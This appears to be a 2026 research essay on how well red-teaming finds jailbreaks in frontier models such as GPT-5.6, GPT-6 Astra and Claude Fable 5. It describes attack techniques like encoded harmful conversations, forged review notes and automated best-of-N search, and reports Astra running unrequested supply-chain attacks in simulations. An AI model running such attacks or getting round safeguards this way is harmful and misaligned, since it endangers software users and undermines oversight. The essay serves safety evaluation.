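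The finding that attracted the most attention concerned what the model did when nobody was attacking it. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that other people's programs depend on. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the model invented identities and slipped malicious code into imitation open-source projects, without touching any real system. UK AISI had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off.

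The news came 25 days after the release, but the behaviour was already public. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (Gooding, 2026) had described it on 4 September, and OpenAI had included a section on UK AISI's alignment evaluation in the system card the day before. People can hear of a weakness weeks after testers find it.

### Sorting the cases

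When a weakness becomes public after release, testers may have found it and the company accepted it, or the company may have fixed it badly. It may also have been outside the testers' brief or have appeared when the model version changed, or testers may have looked in the right place and missed it. The table shows which explanation best fits each case.

| Finding | Delay and effort | What the attackers or testers obtained | Developer's response | Best fit |
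|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, public demonstration | Sixth or seventh day; about 3,700 hours among 339 people | Detailed answers to eight questions on chemical weapons | Confirmed | Missed by the search, or new after a change of version |
| GPT-5, NeuralTrust and Tenable | Within a day; three or four messages in the successful chats | Instructions for a Molotov cocktail | Neither confirmed nor denied | Probably outside the task brief |
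| Fable 5, Amazon | Within three days; effort unknown | Several software vulnerabilities and one demonstration exploit | Confirmed, but called minor | Missed by the search, at the edge of the brief |
| Fable 5, Pliny the Liberator | Shortly after launch; effort unknown | General information on sensitive subjects | Disputed | Outside the task brief, if a failure at all |
| Fable 5, 0DIN | First day; 11 jailbreaks it already knew | Not published | Unconfirmed | Possibly found and badly repaired |
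| GPT-6 Astra, supply-chain attacks | Found before release, publicised in detail 25 days after | Unrequested attacks in 29.2% of simulations | Included UK AISI's evaluation in the system card | Found before release and accepted |

Among jailbreaks, the clearest case of a company accepting a known weakness is UK AISI's partial success against Fable 5, because Anthropic disclosed it on the day of release. Companies accept other weaknesses in more general terms. Anthropic said in advance that it expected people to find narrow jailbreaks in Fable 5, but it does not appear to have known about the one the Amazon researchers used. If every narrow jailbreak counted as accepted, testers could never be said to have missed one.

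There is little evidence that Anthropic fixed known jailbreaks badly. 0DIN's eleven jailbreaks were old, but Hall's figures don't show that Anthropic had received all of them, let alone tried to fix them. The fall from 130 to 11 suggests that Anthropic's changes stopped most of the old attacks, whether through specific fixes or because the new classifiers block much more.

A narrow brief would explain why testers missed the GPT-5 jailbreaks if, as seems likely, the reported hours went mainly into biology. OpenAI might also have decided in advance that a Molotov recipe wasn't worth a delay, in which case the jailbreaks would count as accepted risks. The flattery in the April 2025 GPT-4o update is a clearer example of a gap in the brief, since OpenAI admitted that none of its required tests measured it. That fault was also new in the update, so the case belongs with the version-change failures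 too.

No jailbreak in the table can be attributed to a version change alone. The best candidate is the public demonstration of Constitutional Classifiers, but too much besides the version changed. GPT-5.5 comes close, but there is no record of an outsider breaking the launch version with UK AISI's earlier attack.

The flaw that US CAISI exploited in ChatGPT Agent is the strongest example of one that testers missed, because the team had early access and still found it only in the released product. It also let an attacker control another person's session, which is far worse than getting a recipe for a petrol bomb.

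Among the attacks on safeguards, those that succeeded fastest gave attackers the least help. People got a Molotov recipe within a day and some routine vulnerability work within three days, while detailed answers about chemical weapons took thousands of hours against classifiers built specifically to block them. There are too few cases to establish a rule, and people who break a model to misuse it have no reason to publish. Still, these cases suggest that the public jailbreaks from a model's first day were mostly in areas the developer had put the least effort into defending.

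Developers could settle several of these classifications by publishing which subjects their red-teamers covered, which attacks worked, and which of those they chose not to fix. For GPT-5, OpenAI would only need to say whether anyone had asked the model about incendiary weapons before 7 August 2025, and how it had responded.

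## Do testers with ample time and access still find weaknesses?

Testers with ample time and access still find weaknesses, sometimes within hours. OpenAI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6, which it released broadly in July 2026, more intensively than those of any earlier model. UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests.

Cases like this help test the view that poor testing conditions explain the weaknesses found after release. If that view is right, testers with plenty of time and access should find the important weaknesses before launch, the developer should repair them, and later attackers should find much less. Success in a first round is consistent with this view, but repeated success after repairs is harder for it to explain.

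### How OpenAI and outsiders tested GPT-5.6

Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. Like GPT-5.5, all three are trained to refuse some requests, and a two-stage monitor screens conversations about cybersecurity and biology. For Sol and the cheaper Terra, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which check the model's internal numerical values for signs of a harmful answer while it is writing. If they find any, the system pauses the output until a separate check determines whether to block the answer.

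OpenAI used its 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks with several methods. One method improves a prompt step by step. Another uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the attacking software for what works. A third uses extra computing power to try more candidates during the attack.

A jailbreak can get past the safeguards and still be of little use if it makes the model worse at its task. OpenAI therefore measured how many tasks an attacker could solve with the best jailbreak in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. The jailbreak had to keep working over hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, Sol solved 10.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak during OpenAI's first internal campaign, and none after OpenAI strengthened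 the safeguards.

Four private red-teaming firms got access on 3 June, 36 days before the broad release on 9 July. They already knew OpenAI's policies and safeguards from working with it on many launches. OpenAI gave them an endpoint (a connection for sending requests) that behaved like the product. It also let them read the safety monitor's reasoning and see, as they worked, how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

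The firms had to find universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity and biology. An attack passed the first screening if it got prohibited answers to several test requests, and OpenAI then tried it on longer tasks. OpenAI says it dealt with all the firms' findings before launch, but it doesn't say how many there were or how serious they were.

UK AISI worked with OpenAI in several further rounds of testing. It too could see the monitor's reasoning and the classifier labels, and it had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some worked in long tasks that the model carried out alone, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they did not seem to reduce its hacking ability on public benchmarks. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but UK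 AISI expected more red-teaming to find similar ones.

### What explains the weaknesses that remained?

UK AISI had enough time to search, since it needed only hours to find a universal jailbreak and came back for several rounds. It also saw far more of the system than a customer can, and its brief plainly covered cybersecurity. Poor testing conditions therefore explain very little about the cyber weaknesses GPT-5.6 still had at launch.

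The remaining weaknesses can't be explained much by testers failing to find them either, because UK AISI kept finding and reporting universal jailbreaks. The best explanation is that OpenAI's fixes were incomplete. OpenAI worked on the specific attacks, and the people who had devised them expected similar ones to succeed.

"Similar" is vague, though. A jailbreak found in the third round might be a variation on one from the second, which would mean the repair was too narrow. Or it might use an unrelated method, in which case the repair could have been sound and the problem is the number of methods available. OpenAI could show which happened by publishing which jailbreaks shared a technique and how long UK AISI needed in each round. If repairs were blocking whole families of attack, the time should have risen from round to round.

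More time might have helped the developer rather than the testers. OpenAI could have delayed the launch until UK AISI went a full round of testing without success. Nobody knows how many rounds that would have taken, and repeating the same kind of repair might never have achieved it.

UK AISI's speed also makes GPT-5.6 look easier for the public to break than it is. Ordinary attackers can't see the monitor's reasons or the classifier labels, and they risk losing their accounts. An expert outside the programme might need days to do what UK AISI did in hours, and most people would probably give up before succeeding.

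Still, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 knowing that UK AISI expected further universal cyber jailbreaks. If an outsider publishes one, it will be hard to argue that more testing time would have prevented it.

### Why repairs leave similar attacks working

Suppose one in 50 variations of a disguised prompt gets past a classifier, and the developer retrains the classifier to stop nine out of ten of those. One variation in 500 still works. An attacker now needs about ten times as many tries to find one, but software can try 500 variations very quickly. A test that only replays the prompt testers reported would miss this weakness, because that prompt now fails every time.

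OpenAI's drop from 10.0% to 0% on CyberGym came from replaying one attack, and it shows that the repair stopped that attack, even over long tasks. UK AISI's later rounds were a better test of how broadly the repairs worked.

Developers can instead try to remove the fault behind an attack. Two weaknesses that government testers found in Anthropic's safeguards illustrate the choice. The first let testers get past early classifiers by adding notes to a conversation, such as a false claim that a human had reviewed it. Anthropic patched this weakness. A narrow patch would make the classifier ignore that claim, while a broader one would stop it from relying on any note a user could have written.

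The second was a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations so that the usual detection methods missed them. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of just patching the exploit. A redesign can stop ways of hiding harmful content that nobody has tried yet, but it takes much more work than adding examples to a classifier's training data, so a developer is unlikely to attempt one in the last week before a launch.

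OpenAI's activation classifiers are also a broad defence. A filter that reads only the text can miss an encoded request, but the model has to decode the request before it can help, so a classifier that reads the model's activations may still detect it. Even so, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6. OpenAI does not say whether the new classifiers were running in every round.

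Cybersecurity safeguards are especially hard to repair because permitted and prohibited requests look so alike. OpenAI lets people use GPT-5.6 to look for vulnerabilities in code under human direction, but prohibits long autonomous searches and chained attacks on other people's live systems. An attacker can present prohibited work as the permitted kind. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's full monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber ones. The share it missed was almost four times as large in cybersecurity, where UK AISI kept succeeding.

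A developer can always block more requests. OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and it lets users whose harmless requests are blocked retry them on a less capable model. Anthropic gave Fable 5's classifiers a wider safety margin than those of its earlier models, so they block more requests that merely resemble dangerous ones. Anthropic acknowledges that many users have complained that the safeguards are too broad, which gives it a reason to make its next fixes narrower.

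Some jailbreaks may have no quick fix. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, assessors can raise a jailbreak's rating if it exploits a fundamental capability of the model that would take a long time to patch. For instance, a developer can't simply remove a model's ability to follow complicated instructions, which attackers exploit, because customers pay for it too.

### How much harder attacks have become

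A repair that leaves some attacks working can still be worth a great deal if it makes them expensive to find. The best public evidence on this comes from UK AISI, which by December 2025 had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested and had recorded how long its experts needed. Its comparisons from 2025 are these:

| What differed | Quicker to break | Slower to break | Approximate ratio |
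|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours | 40 |
| Two recent models from different companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Non-biological and biological requests to the same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| A model with downloadable weights and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

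The 40-fold rise compares two different kinds of work. The 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing the public attack that the expert used, while the 7 hours include inventing a new one. The new attack also worked slightly less often, on 89% of requests compared with 98%.

The 7-hour figure may also understate how much the defences improved. Davies, who works on these tests at UK AISI, calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team has devised more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress. If the attackers improved during those six months, they would have needed more than 7 hours with their older methods. The institute thinks a novice would need far longer still.

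UK AISI credits the improvement to extra layers of protection, including better safety training and real-time monitors, and to companies working harder to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. Red-teaming followed by repair is only one of the causes, but the record supports developers who say that testing works even when it never produces an unbreakable model. UK AISI adds that the delay is itself valuable. As dangerous capabilities get cheaper to develop, it becomes harder to ensure that every model with them is well defended, and strong safeguards on the leading models give governments and defenders time to prepare.

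Differences between domains are nearly as large as the change over time. UK AISI says that even in a well-defended category, some malicious requests got an answer without any jailbreak. A company can therefore truthfully report that its model withstood hours of expert attack on one subject while outsiders are breaking it on another.

The rise in effort is also harder to see in cybersecurity. UK AISI needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5 and often only hours for GPT-5.6, despite OpenAI's work in between. Its access may have differed between the two tests, so this is weak evidence that the safeguards did not improve, but there is no sign of another 40-fold increase in the effort needed.

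Expert hours may become a poorer measure of how hard a system is to attack as attackers automate. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With software doing the searching, an attack that used to take an expert all day may require some computing power and very little human time.

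FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures the cost in dollars instead. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published about three weeks after GPT-5.6's launch, it broke known jailbreaks into their basic components, used software to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

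The software found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, and FAR.AI estimates that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one this way. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested, and $24 was enough for cybersecurity alone. The software jailbroke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300.

FAR.AI and UK AISI considered different kinds of attacker, which helps explain why their results for Sol appear to contradict each other. FAR.AI's headline figures assume a low-effort attacker who recombines common techniques, while UK AISI had experts who invented new ones and could see why each attempt failed. FAR.AI also held some attacks back and found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. Together, the results suggest that OpenAI had defended Sol well against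 familiar attacks but much less well against skilled people with inside information.

By contrast, FAR.AI says that every weakness it found in Gemini and Grok belonged to a known class of attack that other developers were already using defences against. If so, finding these weaknesses did not require a longer search. Google and xAI either had not tested for them or had tested but not fixed them adequately, and the leaderboard can't show which.

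### What testers found in GPT-6 Astra

Astra, which came eight weeks after GPT-5.6, is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity, its highest risk level. OpenAI tested its fixes against attacks with three levels of similarity to the original ones.

Staff first replayed old jailbreaks against the model and its safeguards together. None of the previously reported cyber jailbreaks produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into attacks. Staff then tried systematic variations on established attacks, which also produced no successful exploits. Finally, they searched for new techniques and found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added mitigations and was still testing them against adapted attacks.

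The second result is the best evidence in OpenAI's account that its repairs now work on more than the reported prompts. The strength of that evidence depends on how inventive the variations were, and OpenAI gives no examples. The third result means there were still new methods to find after all the work on GPT-5.6, at least for staff who could read the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies.

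Four private firms also attacked Astra's safeguards. They could see the blocking decisions at different stages, and they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock behaviour that the policies block and leave the model able to do the work. The firms may have found jailbreaks that didn't meet these criteria. OpenAI doesn't say how long they had, so readers can't tell whether they had as much time as the firms that tested GPT-5.6.

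We also can't compare the computing power used in the two searches. OpenAI says one measured part of Astra's automated red-teaming took 200,000 GPU-hours, but this covers only running Astra, not the attacking software. The company also says its newer attackers achieve more with the same computing power.

The most important gap is that OpenAI's account of Astra's safeguard tests mentions none by UK AISI, which had found universal jailbreaks in every round of its work on GPT-5.6. By late November 2026, UK AISI had listed a red-team post on Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations, but none on its safeguards against misuse. The private firms found nothing that qualified, which is good news, but the same result from UK AISI after several rounds of testing would be much more reassuring.

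SecureBio did test a version with safeguards, using biology requests that it had sorted into harmful and harmless. Astra's system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio considered harmful, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. It still answered about one in six of the harmful requests, though SecureBio had cautioned when it tested Sol that such answers vary a good deal in how dangerous they are.

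OpenAI gave its own figure more prominence. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, the company reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The later system card gives results for other subjects and for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released that month:

| Jailbreak attempts refused | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
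|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% |

These tests cover only the model's trained refusals, without the classifiers and monitors around it. They also make newer models look safer than they are, because attack software generated the prompts to break earlier models. The reused prompts in GPT-4.5's tests had the same problem. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 10.3% of the severe prompts here, while in a separate OpenAI test it answered 94.3% of severe biology prompts safely.

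But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra. Even if all of Astra's cyber failures fell in that half, it would still have refused about 83% of those prompts, so it can't simply have memorised the test. OpenAI also reports that Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt over many turns, which is closer to how a determined person would attack.

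So the model itself has become much harder to jailbreak. But this doesn't show how long UK AISI would need to break the whole system, and we would need that figure for a comparison with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's closest equivalent to the GPT-5.6 tests is its testing of Fable 5, which was released a month earlier. Anthropic reported that thousands of hours of attacks had produced no universal jailbreak, although UK AISI made progress towards one in its brief testing period.

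This may be a better result than OpenAI's, since Anthropic had chosen such a wide safety margin. But UK AISI had several rounds with GPT-5.6, with feedback on every attempt, and the same access to Fable 5 might well have produced the same outcome. FAR.AI's test can't show which model is more resistant to attack, because neither broke within the test's limits. The short access to Fable 5 may have affected what Anthropic could truthfully announce at launch more than it affected the strength of the product.

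UK AISI has had much better conditions for testing Anthropic's models in the past. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received systems at multiple stages of development, along with non-public configurations and classifier data. For Claude Mythos 5.1, UK AISI got no access before release, and only selected US organisations could use the model at first. eWeek points out that a later review can still uncover problems, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch. Anthropic also loses the chance to have UK AISI attack its repairs before anyone relies on them.

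## How much search would it take to rule such weaknesses out?

To be confident that the public will find no jailbreak in 10,000 hours of trying, testers would need to search for more than half a million hours without finding one. That is about 70 years' work for a team of four. The estimate comes from a simple formula, which is more useful for comparing testing conditions than for predicting what will happen to a particular product.

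### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose expert testers find working attacks at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance of finding nothing in T hours is then exp(−rT). Testers who search long enough to expect one find still have a 37% chance of finding none, and that chance falls to 5% if they search long enough to expect three. So a team that finds nothing in T hours can say with 95% confidence that r is below about 3/T.

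Drug researchers call this the rule of three. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, the true risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. When a drug has no recorded harms, the guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers of medical studies to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Readers of a red-teaming report can ask similar questions.

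The table applies the rule to a team of four who each work 40 hours a week and find nothing. All the inputs are illustrative, including the 10,000 hours of public attack.

| Time without a find | Hours (T) | Highest likely rate per hour (3/T) | Finds in 10,000 public hours at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 160 | 0.01875 | 188 |
| 3 weeks | 480 | 0.00625 | 62 |
| 6 months | 4,160 | 0.00072 | 7 |
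| 3.6 years | 30,000 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 70 years | 584,000 | 0.000005 | 0.05 |

Only in the last row does the public have a 95% chance of finding nothing.

The right-hand column gives upper limits, and the true rate could be much lower, or zero. But even if the rate were low enough to give testers an even chance of finding nothing in three weeks, the public would still make about 14 finds. The formula counts finds rather than distinct attacks, so many of these would be the same attack found again.

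The first discovery of a weakness matters most because whoever makes it can publish it. If the discovery rate is at the upper limit implied by three weeks of testing that found nothing, the public would need about 160 hours of effort on average to make that first discovery. If 10,000 people each spent half an hour on a new model, spread evenly over its first day, they would put in that much time in about 46 minutes. Members of the public can therefore find in a day a weakness that competent testers missed in three weeks, even if the testers had the right version and a suitable brief.

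By the same arithmetic, lack of time is unlikely to explain why a skilled team misses an easy attack over several weeks. UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. If a team finds one every six hours on average, it has a 95% chance of finding one within 18 hours, and its chance of finding none in 480 hours is exp(−80), which is effectively zero. A single find gives only a rough estimate of the rate, though, and this one is consistent with an average wait of anywhere from under 2 hours to almost 240. Even with an average wait of 240 hours, a team would have only about a 13% chance of finding none in 480 hours. A more likely explanation for the miss is that the team had a different model version, worse access or a narrower brief.

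### What each limit does to the arithmetic

A short testing window reduces T, and more hours fix that directly. Doubling the hours halves the ceiling on r.

If the public gets a different version from the one tested, the testers have measured r for another system. Their result applies to the released version only as far as the two share the same weaknesses, and more hours on the old version won't help. Repairs create the same problem. Suppose a team finds an attack after 400 hours, the developer fixes it, and the team finds nothing in the remaining 80 hours. Only those 80 hours tested the repaired system, and taken alone they leave room for up to 375 finds in 10,000 public hours. That limit is too high if the repair left most of the system unchanged, but counting all 480 hours would make it too low.

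A narrow brief leaves some subjects with no search. Each subject has its own r and its own T, and when T is zero the chance of missing a weakness is 100%, however easy it is to find and however many hours the team spends on other subjects. If a team divides its 480 hours equally among four subjects, each gets 120, and the ceiling for each rises to 250 finds per 10,000 public hours spent on that subject. Drug researchers face the same trade-off. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they can apply the rule of three to age groups or to men and women separately, but each group is smaller than the whole trial, so its ceiling is higher.

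Testers can also neglect a technique. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated prompt injection, points out that a product has to resist every technique because an attacker needs only one that works. It recommends that testers report how many kinds of technique they covered as well as how often they succeeded. Automated attackers tend to repeat themselves. According to the paper, OpenAI's GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender, and OpenAI now requires its automated red-teamer not to collapse into one style. A large amount of compute, such as the 700,000 GPU-hours OpenAI used on GPT-5.6, doesn't by itself show that a search was broad.

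Better access makes each hour of testing more productive. If testers who can read the monitor's reasoning find attacks ten times as fast as outsiders, 480 of their hours equal 4,800 hours of outside effort. If they find nothing in that time, the upper limit on public finds falls from 62 to about 6, slightly lower than it would be after finding nothing in six months of ordinary access.

### Where the assumptions fail

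The formula assumes that hours of search are interchangeable and independent, but testers read the same papers, talk to each other and try similar things. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) addresses a related problem in counting successful attacks. It measures how many components two attacks share and discounts near-duplicates, so that ten identical attacks count as one. If we apply its formula to people, four testers whose ideas overlap by half count as only about 1.6 independent testers, and their 480 hours count as 192. A team with that much overlap would never count as more than two independent testers, however large it was. The analogy is rough, and sharing ideas can also raise r, because testers can build on each other's partial successes.

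Differences in skill can make the formula unreliable. Suppose that one person in 20 finds an attack every five hours, and nobody else ever finds one. A company that picks four testers at random has an 81% chance of picking none of the skilled ones, in which case three weeks of testing would turn up nothing. The company would then conclude, with 95% confidence, that the public will make no more than 62 finds in 10,000 hours, when the true expectation is 100. Companies don't pick testers at random, however. If they hire people who are much better than the average attacker, the formula makes the product look more vulnerable than it is, at least until someone equally good attacks it from outside.

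*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of several successors to Anthropic's original classifiers. Bounty participants sent about 569,000 queries to one version without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, similar participants should succeed less than once in 190,000 queries. But experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

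The version that Anthropic considers ready for production did better. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries, testers found one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions. Finding it took 30 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but that result is consistent with up to 17 in 10,000 hours of similar work. The rate of high-risk finds was 0.005 per thousand queries, compared with 0.019 for the oldest system in the study. This apparent improvement is large but rests on a single find. If the true rate were still 0.019, testers would have made no more than one find about 12% of the time.

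T is also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues could only estimate the hours spent on Anthropic's original bounty, and the high end of their range is more than twice the low end, so the upper bound on r is uncertain by the same factor.

Finally, r changes over time. A repair lowers it, and attackers who study the repair can raise it again, so a rate that testers measured before release may be out of date a few weeks later.

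### How success grows with the number of attempts

Several groups have studied how success rises with the number of attempts, which are easier to count than hours. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) describes software that took 159 harmful requests and sent models random variations of each until one worked or the software reached its limit. When it sent each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, unaltered, it got a harmful answer 0.6% of the time. With up to 100 variations per request, it got harmful answers to 41% of the requests, and with up to 10,000, it got them to 78%. Results from the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate after up to 10,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The models are long out of date, but the way success rises with attempts is still relevant.

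The success rate rises gradually with more attempts because the easy requests succeed early, leaving the harder ones. It would rise much more steeply if every request had the same chance of working on each attempt. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in its forecasts by assuming that the chance of success varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, after many attempts, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of attempts and α is small when many requests are very unlikely to succeed on any given attempt.

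Suppose α is 0.4 and 100 attempts break 60% of requests. Then 1,000 attempts would break 84% and 10,000 would break 94%. If all the requests were equally hard, 1,000 attempts would break practically all of them. The same reasoning applies to testers' hours. Testers find the first weaknesses quickly, but the remaining ones become rarer much more slowly than the simple formula implies.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict success at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. Testers who allow only a few attempts may therefore concentrate on the wrong attack.

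Later work has found problems with these forecasts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) notes that Hughes and colleagues drew their attempts in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success, so the attempts weren't fully independent. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied Feng and colleagues' approach to a different attack, and the approach fitted badly because some requests broke almost every time and many never broke in 100 attempts. Nobody can tell from 100 failures whether a request is impossible to break or would break once in 1,000 attempts.

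The results also depend on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for refusal wording, but 50% of the time when a language model graded the answers.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used failed attempts to forecast risk. A prompt that gets a refusal on one attempt may have a small chance of getting a harmful answer on another, and a developer can measure that chance from the model's output probabilities. Jones and colleagues took the ten prompts with the highest chances in a small test and extrapolated to the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

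Even an estimate that rough is valuable to a developer with 900 test queries and a product about to receive millions. But the method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. In the misuse experiments, a language model wrote both sets from the same instructions, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to what they saw. The forecast does not cover attackers who invent new techniques after release.

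### Weak tests and adaptive attackers

A defence that barely works can look excellent if testers only replay a fixed list of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

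The automated attack software repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the system's response and used the score to choose what to try next. One defence, MetaSecAlign, trains a model to ignore injected instructions. Attacks from a fixed public set succeeded against it 2% of the time, while this adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Together, the participants broke every case in a selected subset, while the automated search broke 69% of them. So automated search with a large budget can still miss attacks that people find, at least with the methods of 2025.

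Replaying old prompts measures the search formula's r only for an attacker who never learns, so testers can't use it to set an upper limit on r for an attacker who learns, however many hours they spend.

These results don't show that every deployed product is as weak. Most of the 12 were research defences that the team attacked one at a time, without account bans or staff watching for suspicious users. Some of the attacks received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which an ordinary customer wouldn't see. Knowing the design also helped the attacker, whose success rate against a defence called MELON rose from 76% to 95%. Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort that would take, and they accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. They think the best result a defence can get from testing is that skilled attackers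 tried as hard as they could and failed to break it.

### What guarantees exist in 2026?

Statistical guarantees exist for failures that users run into by accident. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) adapts an old method for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist catches will belong to a species not yet seen. A company counts the defects that only one user reported during a trial and divides that number by the total number of reports. If 20 of 1,000 reports describe a defect that nobody else reported, the estimated chance that the next user runs into an unknown defect is at most 2%.

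This bound holds only on average. In one of the simulations, it fell below the true risk in almost half of trials with 25 reports and in about 11% of trials with 100 reports.

The method could work for a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which ordinary users encountered without trying. It works much less well for jailbreaks, because it assumes that people in the trial behave like later users. An attacker deliberately searches for a defect that one ordinary user in a million would encounter, and can then tell everyone else about it.

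Software engineers have argued over a similar guarantee for fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. *STADS* (2018) estimates the chance that the next input will reveal something new, and argues that testers can use this to show, with a measurable likelihood, that bugs are absent. In one campaign, that chance had fallen to about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues, by contrast, that if a fuzzer runs for 300 hours and finds nothing, we still don't know what to believe about how many vulnerabilities remain.

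The two positions are compatible. A fuzzer's next input may be extremely unlikely to find a bug that a person using another method would find in an afternoon. An automated search for jailbreaks has the same limitation, since its failed attempts mainly show how likely that software is to succeed if it keeps running.

None of these methods establishes a limit on what an adaptive attacker can do. Cryptographers get stronger guarantees by proving that no attacker with a given amount of computing power can succeed, rather than by sampling attacks. A similar proof for a language model's safeguards would need an exact definition of a prohibited answer, but at present two graders can disagree about half of the same answers.

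## Which testing conditions have been promised or required, and what would they change?

None of the main rules and promises made since 2025 guarantees outside testers a set number of days with the exact product the public will get. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest on time, because it treats 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access employees have, an arrangement known as embedding.

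Evaluators have also made proposals. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include SecureBio, has a standard called AEF-1 and published an open letter on embedding in September 2026. Apollo wants outsiders to examine how a developer trains a model as well as the finished model.

| Rule or proposal | Time | Version | Access | Brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Where appropriate, the one with the fewest safeguards | Where appropriate, activations, gradients, chain of thought and system prompt | Four named risks and any others the developer identifies; safeguards under attack |
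| AEF-1 (2025) | At least 20 business days often needed for very new systems | SecureBio asks for one close to release and one without safeguards | Enough for the assessment; SecureBio reports any shortfall | Evaluators choose their methods |
| US executive order (June 2026) | Up to a month before release | Confidential | Confidential | National security risks |
| Apollo's training-run assessments (July 2026) | Alongside training | Intermediate checkpoints | From model outputs to training data and records of decisions | Scheming |
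| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges (September 2026) | No figure announced | Models in training as well as finished ones | Comparable to an employee's | Largely up to the companies |
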